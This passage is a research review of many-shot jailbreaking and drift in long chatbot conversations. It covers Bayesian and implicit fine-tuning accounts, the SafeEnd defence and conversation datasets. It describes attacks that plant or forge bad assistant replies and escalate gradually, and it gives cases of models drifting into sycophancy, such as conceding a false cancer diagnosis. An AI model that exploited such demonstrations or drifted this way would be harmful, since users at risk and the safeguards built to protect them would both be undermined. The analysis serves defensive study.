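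Arora and colleagues fit this Bayesian formula, two versions of the power law and a logistic curve to seven Llama and Gemma models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The tests covered reasoning, personality and harmful requests. The average errors were almost the same, at 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.168 for the simple power law and 0.160 for the logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore claim that the behaviour of language models is compatible with their being Bayesian, but not that they have proved it.

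Formulas that fit planted demonstrations about equally well can still give different predictions for ordinary chats. Suppose two researchers agree on starting log odds of −8 and a crossover at 64 full-strength shots, but one thinks the evidence grows with the square root of the number of turns and the other thinks it grows linearly. If ordinary turns are a tenth as informative as those shots, the first would predict a crossover at 6,400 turns and the second at 640. Experiments that use only strong demonstrations will not settle this, however many shots they include, so someone would have to test weak or mixed ones.

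There is some evidence that the Bayesian formula extrapolates better. When the researchers fit each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the simple power law. They suggest the formula could help predict safety failures in conversations. But they tested it on very small models they had trained on artificial data, where the examples came from a few distinct sources, and a conversation about a divorce, for example, isn't structured that way.

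The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. They found that the training made unsafe behaviour less likely at the start but did not stop the model from learning it from examples. That is, training lowered b but did not remove the effect of the evidence. This agrees with the original finding that training raises the intercept but does not change the exponent, though a later study of the same model flattened the slope with training aimed at the attack.

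### Demonstrations as temporary training

Chen and colleagues, whose tests of many-shot jailbreaking on newer models appear above, describe this differently. They argue that bad demonstrations act on a model like fine-tuning (further training that changes its weights), except that the effect lasts only while the demonstrations stay in the context.

Their direct evidence comes from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They recorded each model's activity for a harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bad demonstrations and plotted it on a two-dimensional map of how that model represents harmful and harmless prompts. After one demonstration, the request lay in the harmful region, where the model refuses. It moved across the map in order as the number of demonstrations grew, and after 16 it lay on the harmless side.

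This shows that the change begins well before 16 shots and builds gradually, at least in two small models. It fits implicit fine-tuning and the Bayesian account equally well, since steadily rising log odds could also appear as steady movement in one direction. The context also grew longer as the number of bad examples increased. Harmless dialogues of the same length would show how much of the movement came from length alone.

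The researchers go further and claim a mathematical equivalence with fine-tuning. Part of this rests on a sound result from *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025). Language models consist of repeated blocks, and in each block a mechanism called attention brings in information from the rest of the text before a small network processes it. If attention outputs z without the context and z + d with it, then with the context the network's first set of weights, W, produces W(z + d). Replacing W with W + M gives exactly the same value without the context, provided that Mz = Wd. Such an M exists unless z is zero, so in this sense the context has the same effect as a change of weights.

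But this is a much weaker claim than saying that the model has trained itself on the demonstrations. M depends on z, so each token needs a different change, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every token. Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes can be written as gradient descent, the step-by-step way that training reduces errors, but they point out that this is true of any series of additions to the weights if you can choose freely what counts as an error. They prove an exact match with a standard learning objective only for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights. Their experiments, like those in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), use models that learn simple linear functions, not models that hold conversations.

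The other part of the argument is weaker. Chen and colleagues write down the internal activity that would follow a small step of fine-tuning on the demonstrations and then simplify it with a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the change proportional to the size of the step. There are three difficulties:

- The calculation shows what a small step of fine-tuning would do. It assumes, and does not prove, that reading the demonstrations amounts to taking such a step.
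- The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and a change that turns a refusal into a harmful answer may not be small.
- The final formula averages over the demonstrations instead of adding them up. Unless the size of the step grows too, a hundred similar demonstrations would have the same effect as ten, yet the theory is supposed to explain why more demonstrations have more effect.

The researchers acknowledge that the approximation leaves out details of real models. Fine-tuning is a useful analogy and could still prove accurate. One could test it by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and checking whether its internal activity moves in the same direction.

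They also used the theory to design their defence, SafeEnd, which adds one fixed question and refusal after the user's final request. With SafeEnd, the success rate of a gradually escalating attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77% to zero on one benchmark. The model still answered harmless questions, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8. This suggests the added exchange doesn't simply make the model lose track of the request, but the zero success rate should be replicated.

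The researchers say a single refusal has a strong effect because it produces a much larger implicit update than a harmful example does. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same refusal had little effect at the beginning of the context. If each demonstration added a fixed amount to a total, their order would not matter. Neither the power law nor Bigelow and colleagues' formula includes order.

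If recent turns also count for more in ordinary chats, the mixed conversation in the second table may be falsely reassuring. A chat could contain 200 good replies followed by 16 bad ones. If all replies counted equally, the good ones would easily outweigh the bad. But if the good replies have lost most of their influence by then, the model may respond almost as if it had seen only the bad ones. Similarly, a few good replies after many bad ones could be enough to make the model respond well again.

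### Why a long enough prompt can work

Since b can be very low, one might hope that good safety training would put some behaviour permanently out of reach. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that it cannot, given certain assumptions. If a model has any chance at all of behaving badly in the relevant way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. The assumptions are:

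- The model's output is a weighted mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, and the weight of the ill-behaved component, w, is greater than zero.
- Text written by the ill-behaved component keeps giving it away. However long the text already is, each new sentence adds more than some fixed amount β (beta) to the log odds on average.
- The ill-behaved component stays bad after every possible prompt.

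The proof builds a prompt from sentences that the ill-behaved component would write. Each one raises the odds in that component's favour until it dominates the mixture. The number of sentences needed is at most:

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

Here ε (epsilon) is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the level of badness guaranteed for the ill-behaved component. If w is one in a billion, ε is 0.1 and β is 5, five sentences are enough. If training makes the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer, the number of sentences rises only to seven, because it depends on the logarithm of w.

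The first assumption is fairly mild, since training seldom reduces a probability to exactly zero. The others are much stronger. A real model playing a villain may well drop the role when asked, so it would not stay bad after every prompt. And if later sentences add less and less evidence, there is no fixed amount β. The researchers say the result can still hold if the decline is gradual and follows a power law. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, for instance, the total evidence grows without limit when α is below 1. If each example's contribution fell faster than 1/n, the total would level off, and even infinitely many bad examples might not be enough.

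To estimate β, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. They compared the natural log probabilities that the copy and the original gave to text written by the copy. The difference was about 20 per sentence, which would multiply the odds by several hundred million. In a separate test, a few such sentences were enough to make the original model disagreeable.

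A yes-or-no answer carries far less evidence than this, because a full sentence can be unusual in its vocabulary, tone and opinions all at once. Some of the 20 may also reflect the style of the fine-tuning data more than the bad behaviour. Still, the estimate suggests that the number of turns is a poor measure of how much a conversation has affected a model. One vicious paragraph might outweigh a hundred neutral exchanges. Researchers could use the same method to measure the evidence in ordinary chats, by scoring each turn of a transcript under the default model and under a copy trained to misbehave.

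The theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and ordinary people have no reason to write it. They would also have to outweigh the model's own good replies, which count as evidence for the well-behaved component. In a second theorem, the amount of bad text the user must supply therefore grows with the amount the model writes. With the values estimated for Llama 2, the user must supply roughly one and a half bad sentences for every sentence the model writes. Many users write much less than the model does, and hardly any of their text is what a malicious assistant would say.

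## What separates a deliberate many-shot attack from organic drift

Most people never try to make a chatbot misbehave, but an ordinary conversation could still come to resemble an attack. Six features might distinguish the two: the user's intent, who wrote the assistant's replies, how many turns show the bad behaviour, whether those turns all encourage the same behaviour, how varied they are, and whether the user keeps only the replies that serve some aim. Each can influence the model only if it affects the text the model receives.

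### Intent

If a security tester and a lonely teenager had the same conversation, word for word, with the same model, settings and hidden instructions, each possible next reply would have the same probability in both cases. The model calculates those probabilities from the text and has no other information about what the user wants. On this view, intent is irrelevant to the mechanism, so an experiment with an attack also shows what an accidental conversation with the same text would do.

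A transcript has the same effect on a model whether or not anyone planned it, but people with different aims seldom produce the same text. An attacker chooses each message for its effect and tries another approach after a refusal, while someone without a plan will often drop the subject. Transcripts that work as attacks are therefore much more common when someone is trying to produce them. Attack experiments can show what such a transcript does once it exists, but not how often one comes about by accident.

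A user's purpose affects a model's answer only through what appears in the text. Someone who mentions that they are writing a crime novel may get a different answer from someone who doesn't, but the same sentence has the same effect whether or not the claim is true.

Sometimes the user's purpose is obvious from the prompt. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes about a million conversations collected from people who agreed to be recorded in exchange for free use of a chatbot. Many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared nearly 10,000 times, and toxicity detectors flagged the replies to one of them 16% of the time and to another 71% of the time. A developer can train a model to recognise prompts like these. But a patient attacker can write a new prompt that contains nothing so recognisable, so the model can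 detect intent only when the user reveals it.

### Who wrote the assistant's replies

The chat format does not record who wrote the assistant's turns, so the only evidence that a reply was planted is its content. A reply unlike the model's usual output might be planted, but the model might also have written it after the conversation had already drifted.

Software outside the model can check authorship more reliably. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe such a check for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. The model's replies can include thinking blocks, which preserve its reasoning. If a developer with a new account changes an earlier message and sends back a later thinking block, the system rejects the request by default. This makes it harder to tamper with a real conversation, but the check can't catch an invented one that has no thinking blocks, because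 the system has nothing to compare.

Anil and colleagues noted that the original attack required a programming interface. This requirement also separated attackers from ordinary users of ChatGPT and Claude.ai, who could not have planted a demonstration. That barrier has since become less clear-cut, but regenerating a reply does not affect it, because the model still writes the new version. The same is true of branching, which starts a new thread from any point in an old one. ChatGPT introduced branching in September 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade*.

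By editing a chat model's replies, a user could plant dozens of demonstrations with no thought of an attack. *Chat Menu Guide*, the help page of an app for talking to fictional characters, explains that users can rewrite a character's reply and that the new wording becomes part of the later context. SillyTavern's *Chatting* describes more control in a program that connects to models through their programming interfaces. Its users can edit, delete or move any message, or hide it from the model. People may edit often. RoboRhythms' *Why the Character AI Edit Button Fixes Everything but Solves Nothing*, a post on a fan blog about Character.AI, quotes a user who edits almost every response "even if it's just to make it feel right", though one remark doesn't show how common the habit is.

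Importing a chat history can have the same result without any editing. In March 2026, Google began letting people bring their chats from other services into Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026). Google's *Make the switch* invites them to upload a ZIP file and "pick up right where you left off", and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives instructions for ChatGPT and Claude. The feature is limited to adults with personal accounts outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. If Gemini receives the old replies as assistant turns, any bad ones act as demonstrations, just as planted replies would, even though nobody intended it. Google does not explain whether Gemini receives them in that form or as quoted material, or whether it would accept an altered file.

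Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended that developers write the first words of Claude's reply, partly to keep a role-play character consistent. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support this, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The change does not by itself prevent developers from inventing earlier Claude replies in the conversation.

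A user of any chat app can also paste a whole transcript into a single message. Suppose someone pastes in forty exchanges in which another chatbot was cruel to their sister and asks whether to report it. The model did not write those replies, and they all show the same bad behaviour, but they sit inside the user's message, labelled with ordinary names instead of the chat format's own labels. These differences may offer little protection. When Anil and colleagues replaced the usual labels in their insult experiment, the attack seemed to become more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered the unusual format. As the examples went on, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels grew more similar to those of the real ones.

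However, those examples came with no explanation, while the worried relative has said what the transcript is and asked for a judgement of it. This explanation is part of the model's input and ought to weaken the effect. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the same pasted transcript with and without the question about reporting it, then asking something unrelated.

### How many turns there are

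The number of turns is the feature on which typical conversations differ most from attacks, and it is fully visible in the text unless the application has dropped or summarised some of them. The two large public collections, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) and *WildChat* (2024), contain mostly short chats. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* has a million conversations with 25 models, recorded on a website where people could try them out, and *WildChat* is similar in size. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered conversations that people had shared publicly from five services up to October 2025. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called InVivoGPT by paying 300 regular ChatGPT users to donate their histories, which run to January 2026.

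| Dataset | Conversations | Mean turns per conversation | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat, first version | 1.0 million | 2.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat, later version | 4.7 million | 1.7 | Karnam and colleagues |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 4.6 | Yan and colleagues |
| InVivoGPT | 138,231 | 6.0 | Karnam and colleagues |

In the first version of WildChat, 59% of conversations had a single turn, and only 3.7% had more than ten. In ShareChat, the median conversation had two turns for ChatGPT and Claude and one for the other three services. A single-turn conversation contains no earlier replies, so accumulated demonstrations cannot explain anything that goes wrong in it. Even rude replies became more likely than not in Claude 2.0 only after about eight examples, and the great majority of these chats are too short to contain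 that many.

None of the datasets is a fair sample of how people use chatbots. WildChat's users knew that researchers would see their messages, and ShareChat contains only what people were willing to publish. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes casual users. But heavy use alone doesn't explain why the conversations they collected are longer, because a comparison group of 300 WildChat users who met the same requirements averaged only 2.6 turns per conversation. People may hold longer conversations in their own accounts than on a research service, in which case the most widely used public data underestimates how long chats get.

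Some conversations are also far longer than the averages, and ShareChat includes some with hundreds of turns. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023), which studied an earlier collection of shared chats, found some with more than 700 messages, or about 350 turns as counted here. It left nearly 10% of the conversations out of its graphs because they were abnormally long. This made the graphs clearer, but the excluded conversations matter most for late-session failures.

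Long conversations matter more than their share of all conversations would imply, because they contain so many of the turns. In InVivoGPT, the number of turns per conversation has a mean of 6.0 and a spread of 17.8. If that spread is a standard deviation, a randomly chosen turn belongs to a conversation with an expected length of about 59 turns (the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, or 6.0 + 17.8²/6.0). On average, then, a turn has about 29 others before it. A few enormous conversations could account for much of this, and the data describe 300 regular users, not the public. Still, the estimate shows that the length of a typical conversation is a poor guide to how much context precedes a typical reply to a heavy user.

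Attacks and chats also differ in the length of each exchange. Anil and colleagues' attacks on forbidden topics grew to nearly 70,000 tokens. In ShareChat, the average user message has 135 tokens and the average reply 1,115, so an ordinary conversation would reach that size in about 56 exchanges. The artificial chats in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) are roughly comparable, averaging 144 user messages in 128,000 tokens. At ShareChat's rate, a 200,000-token window holds about 160 exchanges, well below the 400 it would hold if each took 500 tokens. The million-token window that Anthropic now provides by default with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 holds about 800. The window is therefore no longer much of a limit on how many demonstrations a chat could contain.

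But few of those turns would demonstrate misbehaviour. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.2% of chatbot turns in the first version of WildChat and 3.2% in ShareChat. At those rates, a 100-turn conversation would contain three to five flagged replies, compared with a hundred in a 100-shot attack. Toxicity is also only a rough stand-in for misbehaviour. Nearly nine in ten toxic user turns in WildChat were sexual, and many of the flagged replies may have been erotic fiction that users had asked for.

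### Whether the turns agree, and how varied they are

Flagged replies are not spread evenly across conversations. For each conversation in ShareChat, Yan and colleagues compared the average toxicity of the user's messages with that of the model's replies. The correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.66 across services and detectors. A few conversations may therefore contain many flagged replies in a row while most contain none. Because the correlation uses averages, it can't show whether the user or the model became toxic first. The model could be copying its own earlier turns, but it could equally be answering toxic requests, or users could be becoming hostile after a bad reply.

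Most conversations, unlike attacks, mix good replies with bad ones, which can keep them from reaching the crossover point. Users also challenge replies. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined ShareChat and WildChat conversations in which a reply made a claim or recommendation the user could check. In 28.7% of cases, the user then asked for support or disputed the answer.

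User objections are weaker evidence of mixed demonstrations than they first appear, because their effect depends on how the model responds. It may correct a real mistake, which demonstrates good behaviour, or abandon a correct answer to please the user, which demonstrates sycophancy. Biswas and Lin also found that objections were concentrated in some conversations, so in others the user may have accepted everything. They used a model to label the replies, and one person checked a sample. They counted moving on as accepting, though a user might move on because they had stopped reading carefully.

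Long conversations may contain more correction than short ones. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M averaged 5.5 turns when the user gave feedback on a reply, compared with 2 overall. Part of the difference arises because users can't comment on a reply before the second turn. The rest might arise because people keep talking until they get what they want. Some of their feedback could make the model's behavior worse.

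Variety is the one feature that could make an ordinary chat affect a model more than an attack does. Anil and colleagues found that varied demonstrations led to forbidden answers on a new topic when narrow ones did not. An attacker has to include this variety deliberately, but a user who never starts a new chat produces it without trying. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait* suggests that this habit explains its longest conversations. If the model has flattered someone about a cover letter, a poem, a business plan and an argument with a neighbour, those replies have only the flattery in common. The model can detect both agreement and variety from the text, because both are properties of the replies.

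### Keeping only the replies that please

A user who regenerates replies until one pleases them falls between deliberate attack and organic drift. The model wrote every reply, and the user may only want a warmer or more dramatic character. But the user still chooses which replies stay in the context, and always favors the same qualities.

This can happen many times in one chat. The fan blog's *Character AI Added a Daily Swipe Limit. Here Is What to Do* describes going through eight or nine versions of a single message. Character.AI began capping free daily regenerations in March 2026. In the earlier invented example, the default character makes a sarcastic remark 5% of the time and a rude character makes it 20% of the time. Over twenty turns without regeneration, the default character would make about one such remark. If the user wants sarcasm and generates up to nine versions of each reply,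 the default character will make a sarcastic remark in 37% of the turns, or about seven in twenty. This estimate excludes any effect of earlier remarks on later ones.

The selected replies are also misleading evidence. One sarcastic remark on a single attempt favours the rude character by 4 to 1. In nine attempts, the rude character would produce at least one sarcastic remark 87% of the time and the default character 37% of the time, so the remark favours the rude character by only about 2.3 to 1. With unlimited attempts it would be no evidence at all, since either character would eventually produce one. A model that receives only the version the user kept has no record of the other eight attempts, so it would tend to give the remark the full 4 to 1 weight.

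If a user repeatedly chooses which replies to keep, the conversation could carry a statistical trace, because the kept replies would be less probable than the model's usual ones. A forged history or a conversation that had already drifted might look much the same. Intent would not distinguish users who choose among replies from those who accept whatever they get, since neither group is planning an attack, but selection does. Branching also lets users choose between whole stretches of conversation by going back and continuing from the path they prefer.

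### Cases that meet only some of the criteria

A user can escalate a conversation without a plan. They might ask for a ghost story, then a more frightening one, and by the thirtieth turn the model is describing torture. An attacker who escalates gradually knows the destination in advance, but the transcript could be the same. The model may even be the one leading. Karnam and colleagues found that ChatGPT users followed a direction the model had proposed in 18.3% of turns. The share of conversations in which they did so at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period of the data. Most of those suggestions were presumably harmless, and the researchers did not measure whether they made conversations more extreme. But if a model offers to make each scene darker and the user keeps agreeing, both contribute to the escalation. An attacker is more likely than a user without a plan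 to persist after a refusal, which would be visible in the transcript.

Suppose that in a long role-play, a user plays a prisoner and the model plays a sadistic guard for two hundred turns. The model's replies are consistently cruel, and the user may have edited or regenerated many of them. This is close to an attack in every respect except intent, and the opening message makes it harmless by setting up the story. But if the application drops the oldest turns, or the user hides them, the cruel replies that remain have no explanation. When the user then steps out of the story to ask for real help, the model may answer as the guard. One could test this by asking the same question after the full transcript and after a copy without the opening message.

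A frightened user asks whether a mole could be cancer, gets a sensible answer, and keeps asking in slightly different words for three hours. This looks more like many-shot jailbreaking than most chats do, because the same kind of question and answer repeats dozens of times. The fear behind the repetition may not be visible in the text. If every answer is calm and accurate, the sixtieth is no worse than what a new chat would give, so this is not a late-session failure by the definition used here. Together, the answers may still do harm by feeding the habit of seeking reassurance.

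The user could also reject each reassurance, and the model could concede a little more each time until it agrees that the mole is probably fatal. The model would not give that answer in a new chat, so this is a late-session failure, and its earlier replies do demonstrate conceding. Chats that feed a delusion could follow the same course. The user did not plan this or forge any replies, and the model wrote all the bad examples, so the power law for planted demonstrations applies only if a model's own replies affect it in the same way.

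## Whether the model's own replies act as demonstrations

Self-conditioning is the influence of a model's own earlier replies on its later ones. In an ordinary chat, a bad reply enters the context only if the model produces it, whereas an attacker can write bad replies into the context directly. The model produces far fewer bad replies than an attacker plants, and it produces good ones in between.

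### Replies sampled from the model's own beliefs

Suppose, as in the Bayesian account, that a chat starts with a 1% probability of a bad character and 99% of the default one. The bad character lapses (misbehaves) in half of its replies, and the default character in 1%. "Belief" below means the probability of the bad character given the conversation so far.

The first reply is a lapse with probability 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.5%. A lapse raises the belief to 0.005/0.0149, about 34%, and a clean reply lowers it to about 0.5%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average belief after one reply is still 1%.

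The same holds for other numbers. Let p be the probability the model assigns to the bad character, b the bad character's lapse rate, and L the overall probability of a lapse. With probability L, the reply is a lapse and the belief becomes pb/L, which adds pb to the average. With probability 1 − L, the reply is clean and the belief becomes p(1 − b)/(1 − L), which adds p(1 − b). These add up to p, so the belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next reply equals its current value. This holds over any number of replies, as long as an ideal Bayesian model samples each one from its own beliefs and the user's messages give no evidence about the character.

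| Context so far | How often the model produces it | Belief in the bad character | Chance that the next reply is a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | 1% | 1.5% |
| One clean reply | 98.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| One lapse | 1.5% | 34% | 17% |
| Two lapses | 0.26% | 96% | 48% |

Two lapses raise the belief to 96%, whether an attacker planted them or the model wrote them. But an attacker can plant them in every chat, while this model would open only about one chat in 385 with two lapses. The model also usually writes clean replies after a lapse, and six of those are enough to cancel the lapse's effect.

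As a chat goes on, the belief in the bad character moves towards either 0 or 100%. About one chat in a hundred settles on the bad character, and its lapse rate climbs from 1.5% to 50%. Averaged over all chats, the rate at turn 200 is still 1.5%. At most 2% of chats can ever reach the crossover point, where the belief is 50%, however long they last. If each chat were frozen when it got there, the average belief would still be 1%, but it would be higher if more than 2% of chats were frozen at 50%.

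Ideal self-conditioning can therefore concentrate lapses in a few conversations, but it can't make long chats worse on average. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges, and it seems to mean chats in general. If so, something else must be making long chats worse on average. The user's messages could do this, because the model does not sample them and nothing ensures that their effects cancel out.

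### Why the average can move

One possible cause is the software's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. If we treat each reply as a single choice, a temperature of 0 would prevent lapses in the example, and ten clean replies would lower the belief to about 0.001%.

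But a low temperature could make a common fault worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the character is a flatterer, who praises 90% of what users write, while the default character praises 50% of it. Praise then has a probability of 54%, so at a temperature of 0 the model praises everything. Each reply that praises the user's writing raises the odds of the flatterer by a factor of 1.8, and after four such replies the flatterer is more likely than not.

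Users can also shift the average belief by keeping the replies they like. If a user wants a lapse and generates up to nine versions of the first reply, the chance of getting one rises from 1.5% to about 13%, and the average belief in the bad character after that reply is 4.7% instead of 1%. The mix of chats also changes as users leave. If nine in ten users with the default character stop before turn 100 and everyone with the bad character continues, the bad character's share of the remaining chats rises from 1% to about 9%. Long chats would then look worse than short ones even though the model had not drifted on average.

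The balance also depends on clean replies counting as evidence. In Anil and colleagues' experiment, safety training eventually removed the effect of good examples but not of bad ones. If clean replies had no effect at all, the belief could only rise. By turn 50, about 48% of chats would contain two lapses and have a belief of at least 96%. In the ideal case, at most 2% of chats ever reach a belief of even 50%. Real models are probably somewhere between these two cases. This difference between the effects of good and bad examples is the most plausible way for a model's own replies to make long chats worse without the user contributing, but the evidence for it comes from planted examples.

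Finally, language models may not be Bayesian enough for the argument to apply. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models have the martingale property, meaning that their average forecast stays the same as they add their own outputs to a sequence, as an ideal predictor's would. They gave models the results of 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and had them continue the sequence.

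Over 25 further coin flips, most of the models tested, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and versions of GPT-3, stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor. GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 further flips, more models fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed to behave like a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on simple written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers suggest that instruction training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on coin flips.

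Falck and colleagues' findings are compatible with the good fit of Bigelow and colleagues' formula, because Bigelow and colleagues supplied all the demonstrations, whereas Falck and colleagues let the models generate part of their own context. A model might respond to supplied examples almost as a Bayesian would and still drift when it continues from its own output. Falck and colleagues also point out that small departures accumulate. For example, a 1% chance of a departure at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one in 100 steps.

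The models tested are old, and coin flips are very different from conversation. The test still shows that the equality can fail in real models, but not whether the failure makes bad characters more or less likely. To find out, one could measure the probability of a bad answer at the start of many chats, let the model continue each one at temperature 1, and measure it again fifty turns later.

### When a model's own action is not evidence

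Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *Shaking the foundations*. They argue that a system makes an error when it treats its own actions as evidence about something hidden from it. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, because the chosen box always contained one in the records, when the probability is still 50%.

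The average belief about each box also stays at 50% here, since the model's own replies are equally likely to make it confident in either one. A model can therefore satisfy the martingale property and still become falsely confident in a particular conversation.

The researchers solve this by treating the model's own actions as interventions. When applying Bayes' rule, they leave out the probability that the expert would have taken the action and update only on what happens next. They compared the two methods on a game with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. The system settled mainly on a losing machine in two of three runs when it treated its own choices as evidence, but found the best machine in all three when it treated them as interventions. Three runs are enough to illustrate the error but too few to estimate how often it occurs.

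In a chat, the hidden fact might be about the user. If a model guesses that someone's chest pain is anxiety, the guess provides no evidence about their heart, but later replies may treat it as established. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the user's messages are informative and potentially large when they are ambiguous.

A model is less clearly mistaken when it infers its own character from its replies. The prize's location doesn't depend on which box the model opens, but there may be no fact about whether the assistant is rude apart from how it behaves. A developer would still prefer the model not to make the inference. If the model treated its replies as interventions, its belief that the assistant is rude would stay at 1% after ten lapses. It would also ignore demonstrations planted in the assistant's turns, as long as it took them for its own replies. The success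 of many-shot jailbreaking suggests that chat models don't treat their replies this way.

### What happens when the earlier replies are gone

Researchers can measure self-conditioning by removing a model's replies from the context and seeing what changes. Much of this work builds on *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which took tasks that models usually do well and revealed them piece by piece. In one task, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

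Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the task arrived in pieces over several messages than when the model received it all in one message. Listing the same pieces in a single message lowered performance by only about 5%, so the rewording was not the main problem. The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. That gap was still around 30 points out of 100 when the temperature was set to 0 for both the model and the simulated user.

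Laban and colleagues found that models guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and then rely on it. Adding a final message that restated all the information raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it achieved without an earlier conversation. The earlier conversation therefore still lowered the score, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model's replies or the extra text caused the drop.

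Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute this failure to a gap between what users intend and how models interpret them. This explanation is compatible with self-conditioning, because a misunderstanding could cause the first wrong answer, and having that answer in the context could then lead the model to repeat it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, later tested the effect of the replies separately from the rest of the conversation. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the same kind of task in pieces, then replayed the user's messages with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving the task in pieces had lowered the models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, so removing their replies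 recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

The small average effect combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 50.9% of the failed conversations succeeded without the model's earlier replies, and 14.7% of the successful ones failed. Some of these reversals would probably have happened anyway, because repeated runs varied even at a temperature of 0. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful code. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies.

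Length does not seem to explain the effect. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the replies with one short word raised scores by 0.069, and repeating that word to match the original length raised them by 0.068. The repeated-word version is close to an ideal test of whether ordinary replies influence later ones, because it keeps the user's messages and the length the same. But the conversations were short, and the test measured wrong answers to tasks, not rudeness or failures to protect someone at risk.

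Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. The distance between the replaced reply and the final request made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues, however, had found that a planted refusal had much more effect near the end of a conversation. The findings may differ because later replies build on an early misunderstanding, which keeps it harmful, but not on a refusal of an unrelated request.

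### Errors in real conversations

These experiments used artificial tasks. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, a collection of chats from several sources. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller models with full and reduced versions of the conversation history, and had GPT-5 compare the answers.

Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers as good as those from the full history, or better. Keeping only the latest exchange was also often enough. These shortened histories used about an eighth of the context. Removing all the assistant's replies made quality modestly worse, and removing the user's messages as well made it much worse. One reason a shortened history was often enough is that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

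The histories in the main comparison contained replies from the original datasets, so the model being tested had not written most of them, though nobody had chosen them to cause harm. When the histories contained each model's own replies instead, removing those replies often made little difference to quality.

Keeping the replies sometimes caused errors to spread. In one case, a user asked for code to plot data with one method, then later with another. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first method, which introduced a bug. In other cases, a false statement about a novel reappeared in later replies, or the model kept rewriting code after the user had asked it to reflect on the code. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified it in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and 39.3% of the 150 conversations contained at least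 one case.

To check whether length was responsible, the researchers took 96 of these cases, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated the answers again. The judge found no pollution in the new answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed. Some cases would also have disappeared by chance on a second attempt. Regenerating the answers with the original history would show how many.

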